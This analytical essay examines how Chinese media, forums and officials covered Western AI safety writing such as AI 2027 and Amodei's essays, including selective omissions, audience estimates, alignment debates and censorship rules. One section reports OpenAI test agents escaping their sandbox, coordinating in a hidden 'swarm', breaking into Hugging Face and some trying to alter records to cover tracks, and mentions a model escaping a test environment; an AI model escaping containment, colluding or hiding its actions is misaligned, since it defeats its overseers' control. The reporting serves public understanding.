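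The Yumiok post is the clearest case. It appeared two days after AI Era's article, gave the same page count and picked several of the same milestones, from automated programming in early 2026 to Agent-5's consolidation of power at the end of 2027. It did not mention China either. Its author may have worked from AI Era's article, which had little about China to remove, and so may never have decided to leave China out. If so, counting the two as separate omissions would count one decision twice.

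The shared number is weaker evidence about who copied whom, because all the writers could have taken it from a third source, such as an early English news story or a social media post. Some of them certainly looked beyond AI Era's timeline. Liu Pangpang's column lists AI research speed-ups of 4, 100 and 2,000 times at three stages, which match the English summary of the scenario. He also kept the entry about China waking up in mid-2026, and joked that "we" had woken up ahead of schedule.

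### From a vague phrase to a missing paragraph

Duff describes several changes to *The Adolescence of Technology*. The account 硅星GenAI summarised Amodei's warning about the Chinese government as a general one about "misuse for seizing power". The headhunting firm's translation kept the warning but replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". The new phrase could refer to any powerful government, including the American one, so Chinese readers could think Amodei was criticising strong states everywhere.

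Wall Street News published a nearly complete translation that kept the general discussion of how authoritarian rulers could misuse AI but left out the paragraph that singles out the Party as a threat. Duff places this at the heavier end of his range and AI Era's timeline of *AI 2027* at the lighter end, although AI Era removed far more. His order makes sense if the measure is how badly a reader could be misled, because readers expect a summary to leave things out but have little reason to suspect a gap in a long translation. A single paragraph missing from an otherwise full text is also better evidence of a deliberate cut than an omission from AI Era's list of eight dates.

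Other writers kept the sensitive material but disguised it. The Juejin author called the scenario science fiction and then retold it faithfully. Liu Wei wrote about Chinese spies stealing an American model and about a Chinese AI betraying its makers, but referred to China as 东大, literally "East Big". His blog runs on WordPress, which is hard to use from the mainland, so jeanne_ and eeeee wonder whether he lives in China. If he doesn't, his post is weak evidence of what mainland writers feel able to publish.

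Mainland accounts did not always leave such passages out. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* (2025) reports that in February 2025 some WeChat accounts published full translations of the newsletter's interview with Amodei, including his views on export controls and strategic competition. The host had expected that the interview would not circulate in China. Duff's study and the earlier one both suggest that writers and editors, rather than officials, probably made most of the cuts, though neither has direct evidence from the people who made them.

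Both studies also lack a comparison with other countries, as a reader pointed out in the comments on *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*. American newspapers shorten long essays too, and nobody has counted how many of them left out the theft of Agent-2. Another commenter posted an English version of a column they had written for *Business Weekly* in Taiwan, where mainland censorship does not apply. The column mentions American limits on chip exports to China and warns that governments and companies might race to outpace their competitors. It does not mention that China steals a model, or even that China is the main competitor in the story. One short column can't explain the mainland pattern, but it shows that a writer not subject to mainland censorship can leave out the same things.

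A third commenter thought that Chinese readers who are proud of their technology industry would see the phrase "stealing weights" (the weights are the numbers that make up a trained model), take the essay for more "China bad" noise and stop reading. An editor who wanted them to reach the part about alignment would then have a reason other than fear of punishment to cut the mention of theft.

### Low engagement or a million readers

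The studies seem to disagree most about audience size. In April 2025, jeanne_ and eeeee described engagement as consistently low. Duff estimated that *AI 2027* had reached more than a million Chinese readers.

Part of the difference comes from the period each study covers. The earlier study mostly covers four days, while Duff could include articles from most of the following year. He found more than 20 sources on the essay, compared with nine in the earlier study. His collection also includes more large outlets, and technology and financial media make up a large share of it. Five of the nine earlier items were individual posts on blogs or similar sites, which seldom attract many readers.

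But the low figure was already doubtful when jeanne_ and eeeee published it. They recorded views for only four of the nine items. The two Bilibili videos and the Juejin post had 973 views combined, while the Zhihu thread had 155,480, more than 99% of all recorded views. They say the exact readership of the AI Era article, probably the most widely read of the other five, is unknown. "Low engagement" fairly describes most of the items but not the audience as a whole.

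Most of the Zhihu views also seem to have come early. Duff reports nearly 200,000 views for threads on *AI 2027*. If that figure includes the thread from April 2025, more than three-quarters of the views dated from the first month. In that case, a longer time window would add few Zhihu views, and most of the gap between the two studies would come from WeChat and news articles that the first study missed or could not measure.

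Duff's estimate of a million views is plausible but rough. The sources, a little over 20 in all, would have to average nearly 50,000 views each, so a few very popular items probably account for much of the total. The Zhihu threads alone would make up almost a fifth.

For comparison, *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, by AI Futures Project, which wrote the essay, claims almost a million visitors to the essay's website in the first few weeks and 166,000 views for an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. The subtitled excerpt of that interview on Bilibili had 844 views. Chinese readers seem to have been interested in the scenario, but few of them found it through that video. Most of the million Chinese readers probably read someone else's account of the essay, whereas the website's visitors opened the essay itself.

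### Neutral or sympathetic?

Duff calls the overall pattern "serious, sympathetic engagement" and supports this with the finding that 85% of his sources (52) had a neutral framing. But he defines a neutral source as one that took no position on the essay's content, so these sources are not evidence of sympathy. A news editor may summarise an essay because it is popular, its author is famous or the headline will attract clicks, without having an opinion on whether superintelligence is near. The remaining nine sources did take a position, but Duff does not say how many agreed with the essays.

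Duff has better evidence of sympathy in individual cases. AI Era's summary of *The Adolescence of Technology* compared the power of advanced AI to a sword of Damocles, and described Amodei as "gentle and elegant" even though he campaigns for limits on chip sales to China. The Zhihu user who wrote about passengers in a runaway car clearly shared the worry. Duff also mentions a Chinese commentary, republished on several sites, on a panel that the American senator Bernie Sanders held in April 2026 with the Chinese scholars Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. The commentary stressed Sanders's concern about human extinction and his proposal for an international treaty modelled on Cold War nuclear agreements. These examples show that sympathetic coverage existed, but not how common it was.

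There is more evidence that the coverage was serious than that it was sympathetic. Publishers seldom put much effort into a text they consider nonsense, but AI Era summarised Amodei's long essay within a day, and Wall Street News translated nearly all of it.

The April 2025 items varied more. The Weibo author insisted that *AI 2027* was not science fiction and called for a wider public conversation about the future. Liu Wei thought the essay overlooked limits on energy and data, and compared its dates with more cautious forecasts. Liu Pangpang called it scaremongering, though worth reading. Some Zhihu users dismissed it as half science fiction. Individuals posting under their own names or usernames can express opinions more freely than news accounts can, so Duff's high share of neutral sources may partly reflect his larger share of media outlets.

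The neutral category also doesn't account for what a writer removed. Wall Street News could translate Amodei without comment, cut the paragraph about the Party, and still count as neutral. The cut may even have made neutrality easier, because an editor who printed an accusation against the Party would have to either risk leaving it unanswered or reply and no longer be neutral. If many editors reasoned this way, part of the 85% results from leaving out the essays' harshest claims about China.

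### Reactions to Amodei's essay of September 2026

The tone changed in roughly this way in September 2026, when the dispute over China became impossible to leave out. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes slowing the development of the most capable AI so that safety work can catch up. He also asks the United States to tighten chip export controls and act against Chinese companies that, he alleges, train their models on the output of American models. There seems to be no count like Duff's of Chinese coverage of this essay, or of any other Western essay since May 2026, so the evidence consists of news reports on prominent reactions.

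Chinese state media and the government responded to the essay within days. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Its editorial argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI. The Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's warning as fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). China Daily described the essay as an attempt to weaken Chinese competition, please Washington and keep investors enthusiastic, but it also called for China and the United States to cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* (2026).

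In September, state outlets made competition between the two countries their main subject, whereas only 18% of Duff's sources on Amodei's January essay mentioned it. The only state-affiliated coverage he found of that essay was in The Paper. But the two sets of reactions are hard to compare. The September essay made specific demands of the American government less than two weeks before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet, and the heads of other American AI companies endorsed it. China Daily publishes in English for foreigners, so its editorial is poor evidence of what Chinese readers saw. WeChat accounts such as AI Era may have summarised the new essay as neutrally as the old one, but checking this would require a new count.

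The mood also seems to have changed in technology circles. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) describes a personal blog post from 13 September by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who wrote that he did not trust Anthropic with the most advanced AI and compared that prospect to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The technology sites Huxiu and 36Kr and the state-owned business outlet Yicai covered the post sympathetically, and most comments on Zhihu, the lifestyle app Xiaohongshu and the blog itself supported him. Eight months earlier, AI Era had described Amodei as gentle and elegant. ChinaTalk chose its examples to explain a growing hostility, so they cannot show how widespread it is.

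Chinese commentary on Anthropic earlier in 2026 had been more varied. During the company's dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of its models, a column on the Chinese news site Guancha argued that Amodei's real concern was AI itself. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* (2026) translates his point as "highly capable AI is inherently dangerous", whichever country has it. A reader of only the Wall Street News version of *The Adolescence of Technology* could easily have come to the same conclusion.

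Duff had concluded in May that China had no coherent, state-led account of advanced AI, partly because the four essays were still freely accessible there. That was weak evidence because, as a commenter on the LessWrong study explained, China blocks foreign websites from a list, and even popular new sites often stay open for months before the authorities add them. In the study, jeanne_ and eeeee had suggested watching for other signs that Beijing was taking the race to superintelligence seriously, including more uniform discussion at home and official messages about China's own ambitions. The September statements were official and broadly consistent, but they dealt mostly with American motives and much less with whether China intends to build superintelligence.

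## Arguments in Zhihu threads, Bilibili videos and WeChat essays

Distrust of American motives was common on Zhihu long before the official statements of September 2026. It recurred in the April 2025 thread on *AI 2027*, where users also argued about whether the forecast was serious, how hard alignment is and whether companies should keep their models secret. The thread had more than 36 answers when jeanne_ and eeeee recorded it. Zhihu had apparently locked it by 7 April, three days after somebody posted the question, so the answers are first reactions. The two researchers summarise the answers in English and name several users, but they quote little and do not count how many users held each view.

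### What Zhihu users made of *AI 2027*

Two users, Trisimo Cui Simo and Zhao Ling, dismissed the AI 2027 scenario as "semi-science fiction". The label fairly describes its form, since AI 2027 invents companies and gives dates to events that had not happened. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* also recommends reading it as both a forecast and speculative fiction. But a forecast told as a story can still be accurate, so the label does not show whether the dates are right or wrong.

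Another user, Arima Kana, was still critical of the forecast but took it more seriously because its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had made accurate predictions before. His record is mainly *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he wrote before ChatGPT existed. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, somebody who overlooked the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* and so has an interest in praising his colleague, but the Inference reviewer also called the earlier forecast "shockingly accurate". This record is good evidence that Kokotajlo understands how quickly language models improve, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do or whether China would steal a model, because he had no earlier cases on which to test such predictions.

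Cui and Zhao suspected that the essay was meant to influence American policy more than to predict anything. Hu Yiming, in a more detailed answer, placed it within an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" among people around OpenAI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Hu accepted that AI might progress quickly but objected to the essay's treatment of China, especially on chip controls. Many others made the same complaint. One asked why former OpenAI people hated China when, by this user's unsourced figure, 28% of the company were Chinese immigrants. Some users answered with hawkish demands of their own, including that China should "reunite with Taiwan".

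*AI 2027* had denied the charge in advance, in a footnote saying that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of making a prediction come true, and adding, "We emphatically are not doing this". A commenter called S.K. cited the footnote in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong exchange about an English-language critic's similar suspicions, and pointed out that Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety. The reply was that leaving proves at least one serious disagreement, but that he may still share most of the company's assumptions. Hu's idea of a consensus around OpenAI is much the same, so Chinese readers are not alone in this suspicion. The denial also does not answer a more modest complaint, because a story in which Chinese spies steal an American model can help people who want tighter chip controls, whatever the intention behind it.

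Hu also questioned the essay's assumptions about how hard technical alignment is. The English summary does not make clear whether Hu expected it to be easier or harder. If it is easy, a race is much less dangerous than the essay suggests, but if it is very hard, even the ending in which OpenBrain slows down is too hopeful. Zhang Shengwu objected that political instability and human behaviour could disrupt both the timetable and the work on alignment. This challenges the precision of the forecast, but someone who accepts it can still worry about loss of control.

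Finally, Hu warned against developing AGI as a closed system, with one company keeping the model to itself. Openness lets outsiders inspect a model and prevents a single firm from deciding who may use it. The usual reply is that anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back. Chinese users had a practical reason to care about who controls access, since OpenAI and other American companies blocked access from China.

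jeanne_ and eeeee conclude that people were engaging with the original English text because users mentioned Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever, Amodei and Aschenbrenner. Some probably were, but Chinese media mention these names often enough that users could have learned them without reading English. Nobody in the summary is as alarmed as the Zhihu user Duff quotes about the runaway car.

### Two Bilibili videos

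Both Bilibili videos in the same study had very small audiences, and the study describes them in English. An uploader called 7okis, who also makes programming tutorials and videos about games, published a walk-through of *AI 2027* on 5 April 2025. It had five likes and one comment when the researchers recorded the figures. 7okis mostly translated and summarised the essay, explaining the technical parts at length and adding little opinion. 7okis also compared the scenario to stories by Philip K. Dick and to *Universal Paperclips*, a game in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips. The game draws on Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that follows an instruction to make paperclips until it has used up everything on Earth, including people.

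In the walk-through, 7okis keeps most of the early events involving China but leaves out the peaceful protests against the Chinese government, which the essay sets in 2030. 7okis also leaves out the ending in which the AI kills everyone, and tells viewers to look it up if they are interested. Viewers who didn't would know only the ending in which people keep some control, whereas readers of AI Era's timeline got only the catastrophe. Political caution can explain why the protests are missing, but it explains the missing catastrophe poorly, because that ending is far less politically sensitive than the Chinese espionage 7okis kept. 7okis may just have run out of time or energy. At the end, 7okis asks whether the story makes viewers shudder or seems bizarre to them, and doesn't choose between the two.

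The other video is a 46-minute excerpt from Dwarkesh Patel's three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander. An account called AI深度研究员 ("AI deep researcher") uploaded it with Chinese subtitles on 6 April 2025. It covers Patel's first four sections, on the scenario, the forecasts for 2025 and 2026, why language models weren't making discoveries, and whether AI could rapidly improve itself. The missing sections include "Race with China", "Nationalization vs Private Anarchy" and "Misalignment", which the uploader had not posted separately.

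jeanne_ and eeeee think this suggests that the uploader censored material on control, ethics and power, but the cut is weak evidence of that. The excerpt includes the first four sections in their original order and then stops, which would also happen if the uploader had decided that 46 minutes of subtitles was enough. The uploader also dropped a section on whether superintelligence could transform science, one of the most harmless subjects in the interview. Someone who wanted only to avoid the subject of China could have kept it. The excerpt had only 13 likes and no comments, so low interest might explain why no second part followed.

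Caution may still have played a part, because an uploader who knew that the China section was coming had an extra reason to stop early. A full-length upload missing only that section would be stronger evidence of censorship, like Wall Street News's removal of a single paragraph from Amodei's essay. Whatever the reason, viewers heard how fast AI might improve but missed the discussion of why its goals might go wrong.

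These two videos are very weak evidence about Bilibili as a whole. Popular English-language YouTube explainers of alignment, such as Robert Miles and the channel Rational Animations, are obvious candidates for subtitling, but no published study seems to give dates or view counts for Chinese versions of their work on Bilibili. The studies of comments on ChatGPT videos classify reactions to a product rather than to an argument about misaligned goals.

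### Wang Huanchao's case against value alignment

In a 2026 WeChat essay, Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at the Tencent Research Institute, calls value alignment (价值对齐) a "pseudo-concept". He had defended value alignment two years earlier and says he has changed his mind. The English wording here comes from an AI translation that Zilan Qian posted on Substack with notes of agreement and disagreement.

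Wang begins with OpenAI's Superalignment team. The company founded it in July 2023, promised it four years and a fifth of its computing power, and closed it after ten months. One of its leaders, Sutskever, then started Safe Superintelligence, which reached a valuation of $32 billion without a product. Wang concludes that engineering may be unable to solve value alignment at all. But the team's other leader, Jan Leike, complained when he resigned that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". By Leike's account, OpenAI had changed its priorities. The team's loss of resources is poor evidence that the problem can't be solved.

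Wang argues mainly against three assumptions. One is that values are stable enough for engineers to define them and copy them into a machine. He relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued in 1958 that liberty, equality, security and other ultimate values conflict and have no common measure. Wang thinks developers treat this conflict as a fault to remove. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for instance, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that would score well, which reduces difficult moral judgements to a set of preferences. Anthropic instead writes principles into what it calls a constitution. Wang cites a Berkeley analysis that found 67 conflicting principles in it and no way to resolve the conflicts.

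He also claims that alignment makes models less capable, by 8.3% to 14.7% on certain tests according to a paper from Stanford and MIT. Qian was not sure about this and suspected it might be "a very China concern", because alignment takes staff, money and computing power that Chinese laboratories have less of. The translation gives no title or authors for the Berkeley work or the Stanford and MIT paper, so the figures are hard to check.

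Even if the figures are right, disagreement about values does not make all alignment impossible. Berlin's argument applies mainly to the ethical part of alignment and much less to getting a system to do what its user intended. Two people who disagree about liberty and equality can still agree that a system should not lie to its operators.

Some Chinese academics go further and think even the ethical part has a definite target. In *人工智能价值对齐的目标：自然正义*, Gan Huaming and Peng Zeyu (2026) propose "natural justice", which they define through game theory. Each participant treats all situations that share a structure as rounds of one endless game. They cooperate in the first round, then reward cooperation, punish betrayal, and make amends for their own betrayals. Gan and Peng reach this rule partly through John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose principles without knowing their own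 place in society. Wang rejects that device for AI because a few executives and contractors do the choosing. The rule works best between players who can reward or punish each other. It is less clear how an AI following it should treat someone who can do neither, such as a small child.

Wang next disputes the assumption that "humanity" can act as one party. He argues that a few private companies on the American West Coast have signed a contract with AI on behalf of the whole species, which he calls "value ghostwriting". When Anthropic writes "fair" into a constitution, it is unclear whether that means fair procedures or a fair distribution of goods, and most of the people it supposedly represents have never seen the text. He compares this unfavourably with a certification scheme run by the American Authors Guild, in which a book's author at least has to apply and sign.

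Qian strongly agrees with this part, and it is Wang's best argument. But it shows that the companies lack authority, not that alignment is a pseudo-concept. Wang wants to replace alignment with deliberation, a continuing discussion among everyone affected. If that discussion produced a provisional agreement on how a medical AI should handle a patient's secrets, engineers would still have to make the system follow it, and that work is alignment.

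Wang also challenges the remaining assumption, that values flow only from people to machines. He cites an MIT Media Lab study of 4,200 long-term users whose ideas of good writing became more alike over 18 months, and reports that teachers call pupils who write like ChatGPT "reheated humans". An AI system can talk to hundreds of millions of people at once, so its influence on them may be much greater than theirs on it. Qian has made a similar point elsewhere. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue's *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm* (2026) calls this process "reverse value alignment" and divides it into deception about values, a transfer of sovereignty to AI and finally a kind of reverse colonisation. If this is right, the values a model promotes matter more than developers supposed and deserve closer attention.

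Wang calls what companies actually do "alignment theatre". He adapts the phrase from Bruce Schneier's "security theatre", which describes airport checks that reassure passengers without stopping terrorists. Qian finds this too harsh on researchers who may be doing important work, but agrees that advocates of value alignment claim too much moral high ground for something nobody can define.

Wang would make companies name the people who draft their alignment documents and explain how they settle conflicts. He also wants companies to publish their alignment budgets, and wants sociologists, teachers and psychologists rather than AI engineers to lead research on how AI changes people. People who reject his philosophy could still support these proposals. His proposal to remove words such as "superintelligence" and "AGI" from public debate is more contentious. Qian dislikes the words too, but points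 out that policy takes time to make and AI develops quickly, so governments that wait for a danger to appear may act too late. Another Substack writer replied that Wang had identified legitimate frustrations but offered no better solution.

### Liu Yongmou and a practitioner's reply

The philosopher Liu Yongmou had made several of the same points by early 2024, in an article for *Social Sciences Weekly* on what AI alignment is and whether it is necessary. The article also appeared on WeChat. A Chinese AI practitioner responded on a personal website with *Interpretations and Reflections on AI Alignment*, which opens with GPT-4's summary of Liu's article. The following account of Liu's views relies on a machine translation of that summary into English, so it may have lost some of his qualifications.

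By this account, Liu thought that the dispute inside OpenAI had made alignment famous and might have been a clever publicity stunt. He doubted that anyone could say what AI should align with, since human values differ, change and often fall short of people's ideals. He suggested that a robot dog should align with pet dogs rather than with humans. He also saw problems in both main methods of alignment. A machine that imitates people may copy irrelevant habits, while one that infers what they want may misjudge them because they are not always rational.

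Liu's deeper worry was that people would adapt to machines. To make an AI system follow human rules, society may have to restate those rules in a form machines can handle, and people would then have to live by the restated version. He therefore wanted to reserve rule-making for humans and stop any line of AI development that might harm them. He had little patience for the "trolley problem", the question of whom a self-driving car should hit when it cannot avoid hitting someone. He thought the car could simply brake or choose at random, as long as somebody was responsible for the accident.

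*Interpretations and Reflections on AI Alignment* contains two replies. GPT-4's own reply is that people with different values can still share basic principles, that a system can hand uncertain decisions back to people, and that alignment is an ongoing process. It also claims that alignment reduces risk because researchers intend it to, but this confuses an aim with a result. Liu's point was that a well-meant attempt could have bad effects.

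The practitioner joked that GPT-4 had written the better answer, then complained that Liu lacked a consistent definition and proposed a scale of six levels:

| Level | What it involves |
| --- | --- |
| Fully controllable | People wrote or can fully understand the rules that the system follows |
| Explainable | People cannot follow every step, but a theory predicts most of the system's answers |
| Human-like behaviour | The system considers a question before refusing it and makes up fewer facts |
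| Reason-like behaviour | It solves problems in mathematics and logic |
| Fully rational entity | In effect, a human mind in a different physical form |
| Superhuman rationality | A mind beyond human reason, which would have to explain itself to people |

The scale mixes alignment with ability, so a system that learns mathematics rises a level even if its goals are no closer to what people want. The practitioner believed that language models would not reach full rationality and "optimistically" estimated OpenAI's lead over China at ten years at most. This judgement was about GPT-4 in February 2024, so it has little bearing on later systems.

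On practical questions the practitioner was closer to Liu. They agreed with him about responsibility and wanted an insurance scheme, funded by the state and the companies that profit from AI, to pay for harm. They also wanted developers who had made an effort at alignment to escape heavy blame, a position that serves a developer's own interests. Like Wang later, they thought that RLHF sacrificed ability, and they believed OpenAI used it to avoid responsibility for its models' output. They accepted Liu's fear that humans would align with AI, but expected public authorities, specifically China's censorship and education systems, to speed this up. They dismissed a draft rule ordering companies to correct faults by a deadline as lazy governance. None of these points appears in GPT-4's summary of Liu.

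The philosopher 徐英瑾 (Xu Yingjin) took a position between Liu's and GPT-4's. His *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战* argues that alignment is a real problem and that an aligned system would have to protect harmless cultural assumptions while filtering out harmful biases. He defines a bias as an assumption that somebody keeps despite clear counterexamples. He thinks a language model such as DeepSeek's cannot draw this line because it is designed to reproduce behaviour, while his definition depends on how a mind handles information. He would build a different kind of AI from several cooperating modules. Wang starts from the same disagreement about values but rejects the concept of alignment, rather than a type of machine as Xu does.

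### The break-in at Hugging Face

A real incident in July 2026 bears on this argument. OpenAI had set about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to work on a test of hacking skill. According to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* (2026), agents found ways out of their closed test environment, left each other notes, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Nobody had instructed them to attack it. Wang's objections to universal values hardly apply here, because OpenAI's staff did not need a theory of justice to know that they did not want this to happen. His demand to concentrate on observable problems fits the case much better.

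Chinese commentators disagreed about how strange the event was. About a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Wall Street News carried *OpenAI Agent失控108个小时* ("OpenAI agent out of control for 108 hours"), an essay by the technology outlet 雷科技 (Leikeji). The essay reports that some people saw a rehearsal for Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, and others wanted OpenAI to release a full record of the agent's behaviour. It argues that the AI was trying to pass an exam and went looking for the answers, and had not acquired a desire to rule the world. OpenAI had loosened its usual safeguards to measure what its models could do, and relied on an isolated environment that was not secure enough.

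In Leikeji's essay, the goal of passing the test gradually outweighed the condition of passing it inside the closed environment. This is a good short explanation of misalignment, although the essay does not present it as one. A Science and Technology Daily video from 28 July asked the popular question of whether AI would become conscious and "rebel" (造反). On Leikeji's account, a system can do serious harm without doing either.

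The comparison with a cheating student became harder to sustain a month later. Leikeji and Science and Technology Daily had both described a single agent. On 26 August, OpenAI and two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published two detailed reports, which also appeared in Chinese. AI Era (新智元) summarised OpenAI's report the next day in *突发：OpenAI首次公开入侵Hugging Face完整报告* (2026), which opens with about 1,200 agents that set up an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and called themselves a "swarm" (蜂群). About 700 of them took part in the break-in. ChinaTalk adds METR's finding that at least a fifth of the agents showed interest in altering their own records to cover their tracks. Hundreds of agents that cooperate and conceal their work are much harder to supervise than one student who cheats, even if the student also hides the evidence.

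Many Chinese reports focused more on who helped Hugging Face. The company had asked American models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai), on its own computers. The state news agency Xinhua wrote that the Chinese model had "saved the day" (救场). On Weibo, state-led accounts promoted hashtags about OpenAI losing control of its model and Hugging Face seeking Chinese help. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), a Global Times article, cited Chinese experts who saw the case as an argument for openness and against technology barriers.

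The evidence for a rescue is mixed. Yacine Jernite, head of machine learning at Hugging Face, told CNBC that the model had helped the company contain the attack very quickly. Patel read the August reports closely and found no evidence that open models had provided any significant defence in real time. ChinaTalk concludes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 mostly to investigate afterwards. That use still supports Hu Yiming's case for open models, since the work was useful and no company could refuse the request. But an attacker could run the same model in the same way.

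A widely repeated joke was that if OpenAI attacks you, only Chinese models will help. 世界新聞網's *Hugging Face遭OpenAI「越獄」入侵 證實由中模型救場*, a report in the Chinese-language American newspaper World Journal, attributes the joke to American internet users, although it sounds like Chinese patriotic humour. The report relied on the Hong Kong newspaper Ta Kung Pao, so the joke had spread from English into Chinese within days.

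Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company Qihoo 360, rejected the idea of a national contest in two commentaries on social media. He worried about the persistence of AI agents, because a human hacker may give up after several hundred failures, while an agent can fail ten thousand times and succeed once. He wanted strict limits on how long agents run and what they can access, and an automatic shutdown if they behave abnormally. He also recommended that companies keep models they can run themselves and use a separate security agent to monitor the others. Qihoo 360 stands to gain if companies spend more on security, but his point about persistence does not depend on that. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under China's industry ministry, told Science and Technology Daily that defenders must use AI against AI and treat every agent as a potential insider threat.

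These proposals aim to contain agents, and neither man seems to have asked how to train agents that would not try to escape. ChinaTalk quotes official media, hashtags and specialists but no Zhihu answers or Bilibili comments, so ordinary users' reactions to the break-in are much harder to judge than their reactions to *AI 2027*.

Some people suspected a commercial motive behind the incident. Qian writes that Chinese commentators very often see safety commitments as a way of making money, including in state media coverage of the break-in, but adds that the habit is not particularly Chinese. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* supports the second point with an example from the American social network Bluesky, where one user replied to a post about the agents' notes that the story was "basically a marketing pitch for their models". Liu had suspected a publicity stunt at OpenAI more than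 two years earlier. Such suspicion is a fair reason to check a company's claims, but in this case another company had disclosed the intrusion first, and outside investigators later examined it.

On 30 August, the state broadcaster's commentary channel Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) turned the discussion towards Anthropic. The company had had its own incident earlier in the year, when its model Claude Mythos Preview escaped from a test environment and emailed one of its researchers, but Yuyuan Tantian was more concerned with the company's beliefs. It argued that Amodei and other technology leaders use their faith in AGI and democracy to justify deciding humanity's future from Silicon Valley, and described an "American disease" (美国病) whose greatest danger is the absence of self-doubt.

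Wang makes a similar complaint about ghostwriters, but wants everyone affected to take part in deciding what AI should value. Yuyuan Tantian instead asks for a scientific definition of 安全 that "both sides", China and the United States, can accept, and accuses Washington of calling cheaper and more open Chinese models a threat to 安全. The newsletter Sinocism translated the word here as "security", while ChinaTalk preferred "safety". The complaint is mainly about trade and technology blockades if the word means "security", but if it means "safety", the complaint is also about who decides when an AI system is safe enough to use.

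## Published rules, enforcement records and self-censorship

Yuyuan Tantian belongs to the state broadcaster, but most people who write about AI on WeChat, Zhihu and Bilibili have only a private account, which the platform can close. The rules they write under come mostly from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national regulator of online content.

### How the authorities and the platforms control a post

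Under the Cybersecurity Law of 2016, a platform that finds forbidden information must stop it from spreading, delete it, keep a record and report it to the authorities. For example, the owner of a self-media account on WeChat might summarise *AI 2027* and keep the part in which Chinese spies steal an American model. If the summary is illegal, both the account owner and Tencent, which runs WeChat, have a legal problem.

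The main list of forbidden content is in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (2019), in force since 1 March 2020. The *Provisions* distinguish illegal content, which nobody may publish, from "undesirable" content (不良信息), which authors and platforms should resist. Illegal content includes anything that endangers national security or disturbs the economic and social order. Undesirable content includes overstated headlines that don't match the text, improper comments on natural disasters and major accidents, and frightening material that makes people uncomfortable (Mok, 2020, *Provisions on Ecosystem Governance for Cyber Information and Content*).

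Neither list mentions AI catastrophe, but both give officials broad discretion. In a commentary on the rules, Yamamoto Kenji of Nihon University quotes a warning from a December 2019 Kyodo news report that the Party's interpretation could make a wide range of content punishable. Whoever wrote the summary could defend the theft as part of the plot of a foreign scenario, but an official could call it a slur that harms the national interest.

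Separate rules govern news. The *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017), translated into English by DigiChina, cover reports and commentary on politics, the economy, military affairs, diplomacy and other public affairs. Anyone who provides these to the public online needs a licence, which self-media accounts by definition lack. An account that explains how an AI might learn to deceive its makers is therefore safer than one that comments on the race between the United States and China. In practice the boundary is loose, since Zhihu users argued about that race in a public thread.

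Other rules make particular people responsible for content. In its 2017 rules on public accounts, the CAC required someone to take charge of 内容安全 ("content security"), and a companion text made the creators of group chats responsible for those groups. Here 安全 means keeping out forbidden material, which has little to do with AI accidents or hackers. The CAC revised the account rules in 2021, after publishing a draft that DigiChina translated as *Internet Public User Account Information Service Management Regulations* (2020). In 2023 it told self-media accounts to name their sources when they post about current affairs, public policy or social events. Li (2026) reports in *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing* that the CAC had penalised more than 98,000 accounts for failures of this kind. Linking to the English original of *AI 2027* gives an author some protection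 against the charge of not naming sources.

The CAC also announces several campaigns a year in its Qinglang (清朗, "clear and bright") series. Officials choose a theme, such as fake charity livestreams or misleading travel content, and usually give the platforms one to three months to clean up. David Bandurski, who directs the China Media Project, argues that officials use these sweeping campaigns in place of consistent rules, and that the purpose is to frighten people.

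Platforms have reason to fear punishment if they delete too little, whereas deleting too much annoys some users. According to The Independent, the authorities disciplined the short-video app Kuaishou, Weibo and Xiaohongshu shortly before one such campaign in September 2025. In *Beijing's War on 'Negative Energy'*, Shijie Wang (2025) writes that platforms respond to vague criteria by limiting the reach of posts, or deleting them, without making careful distinctions. Bandurski expects much the same. Neither has a platform's moderation records, so they can show that the incentive exists but not how many harmless posts platforms suppress because of it.

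Platforms scan posts with software and use human reviewers for cases it cannot settle. Software recognises a name or a face much more easily than an argument. The headhunting firm that translated Amodei's essay wrote "large state entities" instead of "CCP". It may have feared an official or a keyword filter, or a first version may have been rejected.

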